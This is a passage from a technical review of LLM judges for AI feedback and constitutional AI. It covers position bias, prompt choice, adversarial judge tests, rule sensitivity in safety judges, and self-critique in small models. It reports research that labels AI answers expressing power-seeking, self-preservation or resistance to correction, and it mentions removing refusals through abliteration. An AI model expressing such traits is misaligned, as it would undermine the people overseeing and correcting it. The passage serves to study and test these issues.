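Position decided more than half of the smallest judge's verdicts. A rough calculation suggests that this accounts for much of its low agreement. If each judge is right half the time on the pairs where position decided, after averaging the two orders, then the largest, middle and smallest judges must be right on about 84%, 80% and 79% of the remaining pairs to reach the agreement in the table. The smallest judge would then be nearly as accurate as the middle one when its verdict was stable. But it gave stable verdicts on far fewer pairs, and those were probably the easier ones, so the two judges may still differ in their ability to tell summaries apart.

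Lee and colleagues compare the largest judge's 78.0% agreement with human annotators to an earlier estimate that annotators agree with one another on 73–77% of such comparisons. By that standard, the judge did as well as human annotators. However, the study tested judges only on pairs where the human annotator had a strong preference, which probably favors the judge.

Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of answers, of which 60 are easy and 40 are hard. It always picks the better answer in an easy pair and the first answer in a hard pair. If the better answer comes first in half of the hard pairs, the judge is right on 60 + 20 = 80 pairs. Its 80% agreement looks fairly good, but a reader couldn't tell from it that the judge can't judge hard pairs at all. Agreement also depends on the order of the answers, and would rise to 92% if the better answer came first in 32 of the 40 hard pairs.

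Now the trainer asks about each pair in both orders and discards any pair on which the judge changes its choice. This removes all 40 hard pairs. The judge is right on all 60 easy pairs that remain, so agreement rises to 100%, although the judge itself has not improved. The procedure requires twice as many queries and discards 40% of the data.

The lost data matter more as training goes on. If 60% of the pairs in one of Raychev and colleagues' batches of 192 were easy for this judge, about 115 would remain. If the policy improved until only 10% were easy, about 19 would remain, and none of them would help the policy learn the distinctions it had not yet learned.

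Swapping also can't detect an error that doesn't depend on order. Suppose the judge prefers a longer but worse answer in 10 of the 60 easy pairs. It makes the same mistake in both orders, so the trainer keeps those pairs. Agreement after discarding is then 50 out of 60, or 83%.

Small open models still often change their verdict when the two answers are swapped. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) compares verdicts on 1,120 pairs of answers before and after a swap. Llama3-8B was inconsistent on 76.2% of pairs and Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on 44.4%, against 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small commercial model. A judge that chose at random would be inconsistent about half the time, so Llama's figure suggests a strong bias towards one position.

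A different measure is how far the first position's share of wins, counted across both orders, is from one half. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports a difference of 0.192 for Qwen3 8B on MT-Bench, a set of conversations, meaning one position won about 69% of the time. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the difference was 0.002. This measure can miss inconsistency, because a judge that chose at random would favour neither position and score close to zero. The two studies' figures therefore aren't comparable.

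Large and proprietary models have this problem too. In a swap test on news summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) found 908 order-dependent verdicts from Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with 329 from GPT-4o-mini and 142 from DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever summary came second in 794 of its 908 cases, and whichever came first in only one. Falcon-180B, an older and much larger model, did even worse. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, found that it gave the same verdict in both orders on only 12% of pairs when asked to reason first. A developer therefore has to run the swap test on the actual judge and prompt, because a model's size and price don't reliably predict the result.

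### How much the prompt helps

Lee and colleagues also varied the prompt for their largest judge. In the short prompt for summaries, they essentially asked which one was better. In the detailed prompt, they defined coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, as instructions for human raters do. They added solved examples to some prompts and asked for reasoning before the verdict in others. The table shows the judge's agreement with human preferences.

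| Prompt | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 76.1% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Short, with two examples | 75.7% | 66.8% | 72.1% |
| Short, with reasoning | 77.5% | 69.1% | 70.6% |
| Detailed | 77.4% | 67.6% | 70.1% |
| Detailed, with two examples | 76.3% | 67.3% | 71.6% |
| Detailed, with reasoning | 78.0% | 67.8% | 70.1% |
| Detailed, with reasoning and two examples | 76.8% | 67.4% | 69.2% |

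The best prompt for each task beat the short one by 1.9, 1.3 and 2.7 points. By comparison, the largest and smallest judges differed by 15.3 points on summaries. Each figure comes from 3,000 to 4,000 pairs, which gives a standard error of roughly 0.8 points, so many of the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance.

Detailed instructions helped with summaries, and Lee and colleagues suggest this is because summary quality is a more complex criterion than helpfulness or harmlessness. Examples helped only with harmlessness. To check whether they had chosen bad examples for summaries, the researchers tried ten different ones, one at a time, and the best only matched the short prompt with no example.

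Examples can also introduce bias. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions, a task similar to choosing between two answers. Some models, including Qwen3-1.7B and the far larger DeepSeek-V3.2, became more sensitive to the position of the correct option when the prompt included a standard set of five examples. This may be because the correct answers in the examples appear under some letters more often than others. When the examples included reasoning, position bias was consistently low.

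Lee and colleagues compared prompts only on a judge that was already good at the task, so their results don't show how much a prompt can help a weak judge.

### When a small judge's labels point the wrong way

Examples can matter much more for a weak judge. In *RLCD*, Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) labeled pairs of answers with two pretrained LLaMA models, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 30 billion, neither of which had been further trained to follow instructions. They then trained a preference model on each set of labels and measured how often it picked the answer that people had preferred.

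| Criterion and prompt | Trained on 7B labels | Trained on 30B labels |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, no examples | 60.6% | 66.2% |
| Harmlessness, no examples | 35.6% | 45.7% |
| Harmlessness, with examples | 40.6% | 57.0% |

On helpfulness, both preference models beat chance. On harmlessness, the one trained on the 7B judge's labels reached only 35.6% agreement, well below chance. This means the labels were systematically wrong, so collecting more of them would not have helped. Only using the larger judge together with solved examples produced a preference model that beat chance on harmlessness.

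Yang and colleagues offer two explanations. First, some of the harmlessness prompts, which they took from Bai and colleagues, also ask for a helpful answer, and the two goals can conflict. Second, a small pretrained model may react to single words, so when it is asked which answer is "less harmful", the word "harmful" may push it towards the harmful one. The model would then be failing to follow the instruction, even if it could recognise harm.

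The figures are for the preference models, and training a preference model can add errors to those already in the labels. A second experiment tests the labels more directly. Yang and colleagues generated pairs of answers, one from a prompt asking for a harmless response and the other from a prompt asking for a harmful one, and labeled the first as better without using a judge. They then had the LLaMA judge relabel the same pairs, trained a policy on each set of labels, and used GPT-4 to compare the two policies.

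With the 7B model, GPT-4 preferred the policy trained on the automatic labels to the one trained on the model's own labels in 86.0% of comparisons for harmlessness, 86.3% for helpfulness and 88.8% for story outlines. With the 30B model, the figures were 54.6%, 47.3% and 36.4%. The 7B model could write a good and a bad answer when told to, but its labels missed much of the difference between them. The 30B model's labels were about as useful as the automatic ones for harmlessness and helpfulness, and more useful for story outlines.

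These results don't establish a general minimum between 7 and 30 billion parameters, because both models date from early 2023 and instruction training could have removed the simplest failures at either size. Agreement with human labels was also an imperfect predictor of how the trained policy behaved. The preference model trained on the 30B model's labels, produced without examples, agreed with human harmlessness labels less often than chance. Yet Yang and colleagues found that the policy trained with it was reasonably good at avoiding harm, and they suggest that the human labels may contain errors too.

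### Judging the criterion instead of the surface

It is hard to tell from ordinary comparisons whether a judge is applying the criterion, because good answers are often also longer and better written. *Reliability without Validity* measures the correlation between the verdict and the difference in length between the two answers, but a positive correlation could mean either that the judge favors length itself or that the longer answers were better.

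The same ambiguity affects policies trained on the labels. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the policy trained on AI labels wrote summaries averaging 164 characters, up from 132 before reinforcement learning. Human raters preferred the new summaries in 71% of comparisons, but adjusting for length reduced this to 59%, so more than half of the gain over 50% was associated with length. Results were similar for the policy trained on human labels, whose summaries averaged 161 characters and whose win rate fell from 73% to 61% after the adjustment. The AI judge was therefore not the only source of the preference for longer answers.

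LLMBar, a test that Zeng and colleagues built, measures whether a judge can pick the answer that follows the instruction, even when the other answer looks better. It has 419 pairs of answers, and only one answer in each pair follows the instruction. For the 100 "natural" pairs, the researchers filtered and edited existing data so that one answer was objectively better. In the other 319 pairs, called "adversarial", the wrong answer usually looks more attractive.

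For the largest adversarial group, the researchers matched each instruction with a similar one from the same dataset that asked for something different. A weak model answered the original instruction, and a usually stronger source answered the similar one. The second answer is often more fluent and detailed, but it responds to the wrong instruction. The researchers then removed answer pairs that ChatGPT-based judges mostly got right and checked the rest by hand. Two experts agreed on 94% of a sample of 80 pairs from the whole test, so the low scores of AI judges don't simply reflect differences in taste.

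With a plain prompt, GPT-4 was right on 93.5% of the natural pairs but only 73.1% of the adversarial ones. Judges based on ChatGPT, LLaMA-2-70B and Falcon-180B were near or below chance on the adversarial pairs. ChatGPT scored low partly because the filtering kept the pairs that ChatGPT tended to get wrong.

Most of GPT-4's errors on the adversarial pairs did not depend on the order of the responses. It gave the same verdict in both orders on 89.0% of the pairs. Of all the pairs, it judged 67.6% correctly both times and about 21% incorrectly both times. The other 11% count as half right, which adds 5.5 points and brings its accuracy to about 73%. Discarding these inconsistent pairs would raise its accuracy only to 76%.

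Giving GPT-4 a short list of general rules, such as first checking whether an answer follows the instruction, helped more, raising its accuracy on the adversarial pairs to 80.8%. When GPT-4 was also asked to reason, its accuracy fell to 76.6%. Zeng and colleagues found that the written reasoning often favoured the superficially better answer, so reasoning can justify a bias instead of correcting it.

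Preference models did even worse. One trained on human labels was right on 70.0% of the natural pairs and 38.0% of the adversarial ones. So when a preference model supplies the reward, the reward may not follow the criterion even if the judge applies it correctly.

### Where small judges stand on the criterion

Recent small models can check explicit requirements, but less well than their overall accuracy suggests. *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tests judges on 653 requirements from 141 instructions. For each requirement, the judge answers "yes", "partial" or "no". In one example, the instruction is to write two grammatical sentences without the letter "e", and the answer includes "A fox hops near a lone tree." The answer meets the requirements for length and grammar but fails the one about the letter.

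Qwen3.5-4B matched the human label on 85.3% of requirements, close to the best result, Gemini 3.1 Pro's 85.8%. But people had labeled 555 of the 653 requirements "yes", so always answering "yes" would score 85.0%. Macro-F1 is a fairer measure because it gives the three labels equal weight. For each label, it combines the share of cases the judge finds with how often the judge is right when it uses that label.

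| Judge | Requirements judged correctly | Macro-F1 | Verdict changed across five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" (calculated) | 85.0% | 0.31 | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77.0% | 0.441 | 35.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 85.3% | 0.529 | 24.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with reasoning | 85.8% | 0.598 | 6.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with reasoning | 82.8% | 0.637 | 5.2% |

Neither small model simply answered "yes" every time, but both were much weaker at recognising failures, particularly partial ones. Judges of all sizes tended to mark partly met requirements as fully met. Egashira and colleagues' experiments suggest that such lenient errors are more dangerous in training than overly strict ones.

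The last column shows how many verdicts changed when the judge answered the same question five times with random sampling. The small models, which ran without reasoning, were far less stable than the other judges. Reasoning also made some of the other judges less stable. Qwen3.5-4B changed its verdict on only 3.6% of requirements when just the wording or arrangement of the answer changed. It may have had an advantage in this test because a related Qwen model wrote the answers.

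A model may also give readable verdicts with one prompt but not always with another. Llama 3.2 3B returned a readable verdict every time in Laddha and colleagues' test with 10 tokens, where it only had to say whether a solution was correct. But when Lee, Koh and colleagues reordered or reformatted the grading prompt without changing its meaning, 10.5% of Llama's readable verdicts changed, and the figure rose to 27.6% when unreadable outputs were counted as changes. Qwen3.5-4B's figure was 6.3% either way.

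## Applying a written constitution

If a developer rewrites the constitution, the judge's verdicts should change accordingly, which is harder than applying one fixed criterion. In constitutional AI, the judge chooses which of two answers fits a principle better. The supervised stage also uses principles, but there a model criticises an answer by saying where it breaks a principle, then rewrites the answer to comply.

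A model can be good at choosing between responses but bad at rewriting them. To choose, it only has to output a single letter, but a rewrite has to be a good answer, so clumsy writing can spoil it even when the model has recognized the harm. A small model that fails at constitutional AI as a whole may therefore still be an adequate judge. The figures of 22, 52 and 175 billion parameters come from tests of different abilities, and only the 52-billion figure comes from testing models as judges.

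### Applying the principle or following a habit

A judge's verdicts can match a principle even if the principle has no effect on them. Many models already favour polite, cautious answers because of their earlier training, so they will often pick the less harmful answer whether or not that principle is in the constitution. The labels look good, and the problem becomes visible only when the developer changes the constitution and the labels stay the same.

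Reversing a principle tests whether the judge is applying it. The judge compares the same pair of answers twice, first under an instruction to choose the less harmful one and then under an instruction to choose the more harmful one. Its verdict flips if it is applying the principle and stays the same if it is choosing out of habit.

The two results together give a rough estimate of how often the principle is in control. Suppose the judge applies the principle on a share f of the pairs. On the rest it follows a fixed habit, which matches the original principle with probability t. Its accuracy is then

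f + (1 − f)t under the original principle, and

f + (1 − f)(1 − t) under the reversed one.

The two accuracies add up to 1 + f, so f, the share of pairs on which the judge applies the principle, is their sum minus one. A judge that is right on 90% of pairs under the original principle and 30% under the reversed one applies the principle on 20% of them. The other 70 points of its 90% accuracy come from a habit that happens to agree with the original principle.

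The estimate assumes that both versions of the principle are equally easy to follow, which may not be true when the principle is about harm. Safety training can make a model refuse to pick the more harmful answer. A weak model may also react to the word "harmful" in either version, as Yang and colleagues suspected of their 7-billion-parameter LLaMA judge. Reversing a more neutral principle, such as a preference for formal language, would avoid both problems.

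Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) run a similar test in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, but they relax the rules instead of reversing them. Their judges read written safety rules and a record of what an AI agent did, then label the agent's behaviour safe or unsafe. The strict and lenient versions of the rules cover the same risks but set different thresholds. For example, the strict version forbids any violation, while the lenient version forbids only clear and significant ones. Each judge assessed 200 records under both versions.

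In a separate test, the researchers reworded the rules, and three annotators had to agree that each new version meant the same as the original. The last column of the table shows how many more verdicts changed after rewording than when the judge answered the same prompt again.

| Judge | Verdicts changed, strict to lenient | Changes from unsafe to safe | Extra changes after equivalent rewording |
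|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.5% | 141 of 141 | 3.5 points |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 61.5% | 122 of 123 | 1.1 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.0% | 118 of 118 | −0.8 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.0% | 70 of 70 | 7.6 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.0% | 64 of 64 | 3.6 points |

The rules clearly influenced all five judges, since almost every change went in the expected direction. But the size of the effect varied widely, with the same two texts changing a third of Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts and more than two thirds of DeepSeek-V3.2's. Human annotators had labeled these records under both a strict and a lenient standard, and in the main sample of 300 the researchers made sure that the two labels differed for half. If the 200 records had the same balance, about half of the verdicts should have changed. DeepSeek-V3.2 would then have changed too many and Claude Haiku 4.5 too few, though the annotators'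 two standards may not exactly match the wording of the rules.

Weng and colleagues conclude that judges respond about as strongly to rewording that keeps the meaning as to real changes in the rules. Their figures don't support this for the switch from strict to lenient rules, which changed at least 32% of verdicts, while no rewording that kept the meaning added more than about 10 points. The conclusion holds up better for small changes. Moving the exceptions from the middle of the rules to a section at the front added up to 9.1 points. For all four smaller judges, this changed more verdicts than weakening "must not" to "should avoid", which does change the meaning, although some differences are slight. One judge had repeatedly labeled an agent unsafe for refusing a plainly illegal request, but changed its verdict to safe when an irrelevant exception was moved.

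GPT-5.6 Sol's verdicts were no less stable after rewording than when it answered the same prompt again, so its remaining changes of verdict look like random variation rather than sensitivity to wording. Of those changes, 31% fell on clear cases with equivalent rules. GPT-5.6 Sol was the only frontier-scale judge in the study, so the study can't show how stability improves with capability.

Relaxing the rules is also an easier test than reversing a principle. A judge could pass it by ranking all the records on one fixed scale of riskiness and moving the line between safe and unsafe. But a judge that compares two answers picks whichever ranks higher, regardless of where the line is, so a new principle can change its choice only by changing the order.

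Two recent benchmarks test more directly whether a judge follows a principle. *RewardAnything* (2025) introduces RABench, which measures whether a reward model adapts its criteria to a principle stated in plain language. *RLBFF* (2025) introduces PrincipleBench, which has 487 pairs of answers. In each pair, all three annotators agreed that one answer satisfies a given principle and the other doesn't. The principles cover faults such as repetition, irrelevant information, awkward phrasing and replying in the wrong language, so a judge with a general preference for good writing could do well without following the principle. Asking the judge to choose the answer with the fault would turn the same pairs into a reversed-principle test without new labels.

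*The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Ganguli, Askell and colleagues, 2023) describes an older experiment that pushed models in opposite directions. The researchers asked models to fill in a missing pronoun in sentences about people at work, such as a nurse whose shift is ending. They then measured the correlation between the probability of a female pronoun and the share of women in each occupation. Without special instructions, the correlation was about 0.6 at every model size. It fell to about zero when the researchers told a 175-billion-parameter model to avoid stereotypes and reason first, and rose to nearly one when they told it to match the employment statistics. But the second instruction included the percentages for the occupation, so the model only had to follow a stated number. The task also required the model to choose a pronoun rather than judge someone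 else's answer.

### Choosing between answers: the 438 comparisons

The evidence behind the 52-billion figure comes from Bai and colleagues' tests of whether language models could choose the most helpful, honest and harmless answer well enough to replace human labels. They started with 221 comparisons that Anthropic researchers had written and ranked for an earlier paper. Models already got well over 90% of these right, which left little room to measure progress, so the team wrote 217 harder ones. Most of the new comparisons test subtle points of harmlessness, and in some the right choice is a harmless and helpful reply rather than an evasive one.

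The researchers compared two graders on all 438 questions, a preference model trained on several hundred thousand human comparisons and a language model prompted as a judge without that training. Larger language models were more accurate. Reasoning before choosing improved the larger models' accuracy significantly, and averaging over five samples of reasoning improved it a little further.

With reasoning, the largest language models came close to the preference models, and Bai and colleagues extrapolated that models above 52 billion parameters would compete with them. The largest models in the series had 52 billion parameters, so this claim goes beyond the data. Matching a preference model trained on a great deal of human data is also a high standard, and a smaller judge could fall short of it and still improve a policy.

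The combined score also doesn't show how well a model does on the harder half. A model that is right on 92% of the older comparisons and 75% of the new ones scores about 84% overall. With 438 questions, the standard error at that score is nearly 2 percentage points, so small gaps between a judge and a preference model may be due to chance. Because Anthropic's researchers chose the right answers to the new questions, accuracy partly measures agreement with their view of a good reply.

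In two further tests, models classified whole conversations. In the first, they judged whether the assistant had behaved harmfully or ethically in each of 254 conversations. In the second, they assigned one of nine labels to each of 287 harmful exchanges. Reasoning and solved examples both improved performance on the first test. That test was easy in one respect, because the researchers kept only conversations that both a crowdworker and a separate reviewer had rated at either end of the scale.

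None of these tests changed the principle and checked whether the verdicts changed too. The closest evidence in the paper comes from training. Early policies tended to lecture users, so the team rewrote some principles to tell the judge to avoid preachy or accusatory answers. The policy's behaviour then seemed to improve, which suggests that the judge responded to the wording. The team also found that drawing on 16 principles made the preference model more robust than using a single one. Both observations are qualitative, and the paper did not measure the size of either effect.

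Sometimes a principle doesn't settle the choice. In a later replication, the judge had to pick whichever of two answers was less toxic, racist, sexist or socially biased. One answer declined to name successful bank robbers, saying this would take too much research, and the other warned that robbery is a serious crime. Neither seems to be any of those things, yet the judge still picked the first. A verdict like this has to come from something other than the principle, and drawing principles at random from a constitution will produce many such mismatches.

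### How much a principle leaves to the judge

A judge has to reason more to apply a general principle than a specific one, because it must work out for itself what matters. Suppose an AI's answer expresses a wish to keep as many options open for itself as possible. If the principle names that wish, the judge only has to recognise it. If the principle is to prefer what is best for humanity, the judge must also infer that an AI with such a wish might resist correction and that this could be bad for people, then weigh that danger against whatever is good about the answer.

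Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, compared a specific constitution with a general one. They chose five traits that an AI might express: a desire for power, self-preservation, self-replication or its own identity, and a tendency to seek risks. The specific constitution had four principles for each trait. The general one had nine principles in total, all variations on doing what is best for humanity.

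A pretrained judge with 175 billion parameters used each constitution to label pairs of answers. The researchers trained preference models of five sizes, from 6.4 to 175 billion parameters, on the judge's labels. They tested these models on nine sets of questions about the traits and closely related ones, and most sets had 1,000 questions. A typical question is whether the AI would agree that it should reshape politics and the economy to serve its own goals. For this question, the preference model is right if it scores "no" above "yes".

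With the general constitution, the preference models worked adequately only at 175 billion parameters. The 175-billion figure comes from this result and describes the preference model. The judge had 175 billion parameters in every run, so the experiment can't show how large a judge needs to be. The preference model isn't given the constitution and has to learn what the judge rewarded from questions, answers and labels alone. Labels based on humanity's interests may reflect many features of an answer at once, which probably makes the pattern harder to learn than one based on a single named trait.

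Preference models trained on the specific constitution also improved sharply between 52 and 175 billion parameters, so generality was not the only difficulty. The 52-billion-parameter model already did reasonably well on the desire for survival, the desire for power and risk-seeking. Each question counts as right or wrong, which can make a gradual improvement look sudden. The jump depended on which model had written the training answers. It appeared with answers from a 6.4-billion-parameter model, but there was no marked jump with answers from a 175-billion-parameter one, because even the largest preference models never became very accurate. Kundu and colleagues suggest that the smaller model's answers were more varied, so a pair was more likely to show a real difference for the judge to label.

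On 500 comparisons testing for ordinary harm, where four crowdworkers had agreed which answer was less harmful, even the smaller preference models trained on the general constitution did rather well. The largest one was trained on general questions about AI traits, without any labels aimed at ordinary harm, yet it beat a preference model of the same size trained on human labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. On the desire for a separate identity, however, the general constitution's preference models were right only about 60% of the time. The researchers attribute this to a weaker link between an AI's sense of identity and the good of humanity.

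The researchers then trained 175-billion-parameter policies with the general constitution. When they added human labels for helpfulness, crowdworkers found the policy nearly as harmless as one trained with the original constitutional method, and about as helpful. Without the human labels, the policy became evasive after about 250 training steps and grew steadily less helpful.

Kundu and colleagues see a potentially serious problem in leaving the meaning of "good for humanity" to the model. Its interpretation will depend on the text it was trained on, and therefore on culture, language and period. This also limits the reversed-principle test. A judge may pass by flipping its verdict when told to choose what is worst for humanity, even though its idea of what is good for humanity comes entirely from its training. The more general the principle, the less a pass shows about whether the judge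 applies it as its developers intended.

A judge might make up for a vague instruction by writing its own specific principles. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025), which presents DeepSeek's 27-billion-parameter judge DeepSeek-GRM-27B, tested this idea in a preliminary experiment. A model's own principles barely improved its grading. The researchers then had GPT-4o write principles and kept only those that had led to correct scores. On a set of difficult chat comparisons, these filtered principles raised one model's accuracy from 75.9% with its own principles to 77.8%, and another's from 64.0% to 68.0%. Part of the gain may come from the filtering, because the researchers used the correct answers to select the principles. Still, the same models graded better with better principles, which suggests that choosing suitable criteria is a separate difficulty from applying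 them.

### Criticising and rewriting

To test whether critiques were necessary, Bai and colleagues had models revise harmful answers either directly or after writing a critique. A 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on human labels scored the revisions for harmlessness. Writing a critique first made small models' revisions noticeably less harmful but made almost no difference for large models.

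Writing a critique may have helped the small models by letting them deal with the problem in two steps, while the large models could manage it in one. The result therefore does not mean that small models were better critics. The quality of the critique seems to have mattered little. In the samples the researchers read from the 52-billion-parameter model, the critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were usually less harmful than the original answers.

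"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" includes an example of how a model's critiques can go wrong. A user asks how to steal from a grocery store, and the model gives practical tips. The first critique correctly identifies the answer as encouraging crime, and the first revision advises against theft and mentions food banks. The second critique describes the new answer as perfect. The third faults the answer for not mentioning that theft is illegal, although it did. The fourth criticizes the discussion as possibly too intense for young children, though no child had come up in the conversation. That last criticism makes more sense given that one of the randomly drawn principles is about whether an answer is suitable for young children.

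After the first revision, little harmful content remained to critique. The model is also told directly to remove harmful content when it revises, so it can do this without a sound critique. Across the full set of prompts, harmlessness scores rose with each of the four revisions, while scores for pure helpfulness fell. The researchers warn that high scores from the preference model are less reliable. Using more principles did not raise the harmlessness scores, although the researchers believed it made the revisions more varied.

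A correct critique doesn't guarantee a correct verdict. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), judges list the evidence for and against a claim and then rule on it, and their instructions allow them to rule that the evidence conflicts. When judges ruled for one side even though the evidence conflicted, their own lists usually included evidence for the other side. The two open-weight judges listed such evidence less often, in 27 of 58 cases and 13 of 37. Whenever a judge did list it, the judge had found the contrary evidence and still chose the wrong verdict. Asking a judge for a critique is therefore a poor substitute for testing its verdicts.

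### Where the 22-billion figure comes from

Ganguli and colleagues reported that "moral self-correction" emerges at 22 billion parameters. They tested eight model sizes, from 810 million to 175 billion parameters, all trained on the same human feedback. They compared the models' answers to questions with and without an added instruction to avoid bias. In a third condition, the models also reasoned about how to avoid bias before answering. Despite the name "self-correction", the models did not critique or revise an earlier answer.

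The main test was BBQ, a set of 58,492 questions about social stereotypes. In one, a grandfather and grandson are trying to book a cab with an app, and the question is which of them was uncomfortable using the phone. The text doesn't include this information, so the right answer is that it can't be determined. The bias score is 1 if every answer that names a person matches the stereotype, −1 if every one contradicts it, and 0 if there is no tendency toward or against it.

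Without the instruction, the bias score was near zero in models below 22 billion parameters and rose to about 0.20 in larger ones. At 175 billion parameters, the instruction alone reduced the score by about 43%, and the instruction and reasoning together reduced it by about 84%. The smaller models had almost no bias for the instruction to remove, so this test can't show whether they could correct themselves. Their low score also doesn't show that they were fair, because a model that names one of the two people at random also scores about zero.

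The pronoun test supports the figure better, because models of every size had a bias to correct, and the instruction to avoid stereotypes reduced it only in models with at least 22 billion parameters. The next smaller model had 13 billion, so the change happens somewhere between the two sizes. In a third test, about admitting students to a law class, the instruction had a strong effect only at 52 billion parameters. In smaller models, the student's race made almost no difference with or without the instruction. At 52 billion, the model was about 15% less likely to admit Black students than white ones without the instruction. With it, the model overcorrected and was about 5% more likely to admit Black students.

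*Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (2024) reports the same kind of behaviour in models with as few as 3.8 billion parameters. It attributes the ability to safety training as well as size, and finds that more specific instructions work better. Ganguli and colleagues had attributed their own result to two abilities, following instructions and learning from text what counts as harm. Better training can improve both without adding parameters. Their experiment also suggests this, since further training on human feedback reduced the largest model's bias on BBQ, most of all when it had the instruction. The 22-billion figure therefore applies to one series of models with one kind of training, and later models with more training could do the same at a smaller size.

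This ability may not have much to do with judging. *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) tested models and concluded that they are not very sensitive to moral differences and do not use outside feedback well. A model may give a less biased answer because the instruction makes cautious wording more likely, even if it couldn't reliably pick the less biased of two answers. A judge needs to be able to make that choice, which Ganguli and colleagues did not test.

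### Constitutional AI with 7 to 9 billion parameters

Two studies from 2025 tried the method on small open models. Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, repeated both stages with Llama 3-8B. After teaching the model to follow instructions, Zhang fine-tuned it on about 10,000 of its own revised answers to harmful questions from Anthropic's data. In the second stage, GPT-4o judged pairs of answers using Anthropic's principles. Zhang dropped the 3% of pairs for which GPT-4o gave no clear preference, then trained the model with DPO on about 5,000 of GPT-4o's choices.

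| Measure | Before constitutional training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests that succeeded | 71% | 42% |
| Conversation quality, first turn (out of 10) | 6.84 | 6.63 |
| Conversation quality, second turn (out of 10) | 5.28 | 4.28 |
| Conversation quality, average | 6.05 | 5.46 |

The success rate of harmful requests fell by 29 points, or about 41% of its starting value, which the paper reports as an improvement of roughly 40% in harmlessness. Average conversation quality, the paper's measure of helpfulness, fell by just under 10%. Nearly all of that loss came in the second turn, where the model had to continue a conversation. The trained model also began to repeat itself. It ended one conversation by repeatedly thanking the user and wishing them a great day.

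Zhang traced the repetition to the first stage, where many of the revised answers contained strings of repeated emojis and the model learned to repeat from them. This was a failure of writing that occurred before any judge had compared two answers. The judge in the second stage was GPT-4o, a far more capable model, so the experiment provides no evidence about whether an 8-billion-parameter model can judge.

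The strong judge did not repair the damage, plausibly because both answers in each pair came from the same fine-tuned model and could have the same fault. The principles required the judge to choose the less harmful answer, and repeating a friendly farewell is harmless, so even a judge that applied them perfectly would have had little reason to penalise it.

Zhang's replication tested one model of one size, so it can't establish Zhang's suggestion that self-improvement is an emergent ability that small models lack. Its two stages also used only harmful questions, without the original's helpful answers and human labels for helpfulness, which could explain some of the loss in helpfulness. Zhang proposes having a stronger model clean up the revisions before training, which would fix the writing but wouldn't show whether the judge needs to be larger.

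The second study, *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?* (Chacón Menke and Tan, 2025), tested self-critique and rewriting, without further training, in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. To separate the effect of self-critique from that of earlier safety training, Chacón Menke and Tan first removed the models' tendency to refuse through abliteration, which suppresses one direction in a model's internal activity. Each model then answered 90 harmful prompts, 15 from each of six categories, criticised its answers and rewrote them.

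The two models built on Llama improved most. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which had learned to reason step by step from the larger DeepSeek-R1, produced no harmful revisions in several categories. The table compares these results with the same models' results on two other tests after abliteration. In one, the model answers yes or no to whether a described action is wrong. The other consists of multiple-choice questions about illegal activities.

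| Model | Yes-or-no moral questions | Multiple-choice questions on illegal activities | Result of self-critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 56.2% | 77.4% | Largest reduction in harm |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.4% | 83.8% | Large reduction |
| Gemma-2-9B | 71.8% | 81.3% | Limited reduction |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.7% | 82.1% | Limited reduction |

The models that were better at recognising harm in a test were not always better at removing it from their own answers. The best model at self-critique had the lowest score on the multiple-choice questions. Gemma-2-9B had the highest score on the moral questions, but its own answers improved little.

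The models also failed for different reasons. Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B mostly failed at the critique, not noticing that the answer was harmful. Some critiques suggested ways to make a harmful answer more effective. Llama-3.1-8B failed at the rewrite. It often identified the harm correctly, but then added warnings and left the dangerous content in place, although the instructions told it to refuse if the question itself was harmful. The DeepSeek model failed less often, sometimes at the critique and sometimes at the rewrite.

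The failures to notice harm look more like failures of judging, but they also depended on how the researchers asked the question. Before abliteration, Qwen2.5-7B answered 73.7% of the yes-or-no moral questions correctly. Afterwards, it almost always answered "no" when asked whether something was wrong, and its score fell to near chance. It could still identify harmful situations in multiple-choice questions. Chacón Menke and Tan conclude that the model retained its knowledge of safety but could not apply it in an open-ended critique. They attribute part of the difference between the models to abliteration, which damaged Qwen2.5-7B more than the Llama models. Abliteration explains less about Gemma-2-9B, whose score on the moral questions fell by only 2 points.

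A judge in constitutional AI answers a multiple-choice question, the format in which all four models did best, so their poor critiques are weak evidence against using models of this size as judges. But picking out harm in a standard test is easier than comparing two answers that both look acceptable, which the judge has to do more often as the policy improves. To find out whether these small models can judge well enough, researchers would need to ask them to choose between answers under a principle and its reverse, then train policies on their choices.

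## Giving calibrated scores

A soft label records how strongly the judge prefers an answer. It improves on a bare verdict only if the judge is right more often when it gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.95 than when it gives 0.55. A judge is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, a calibrated judge is right on about 70% of the pairs where it gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.7.

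### Calibration, accuracy and ranking

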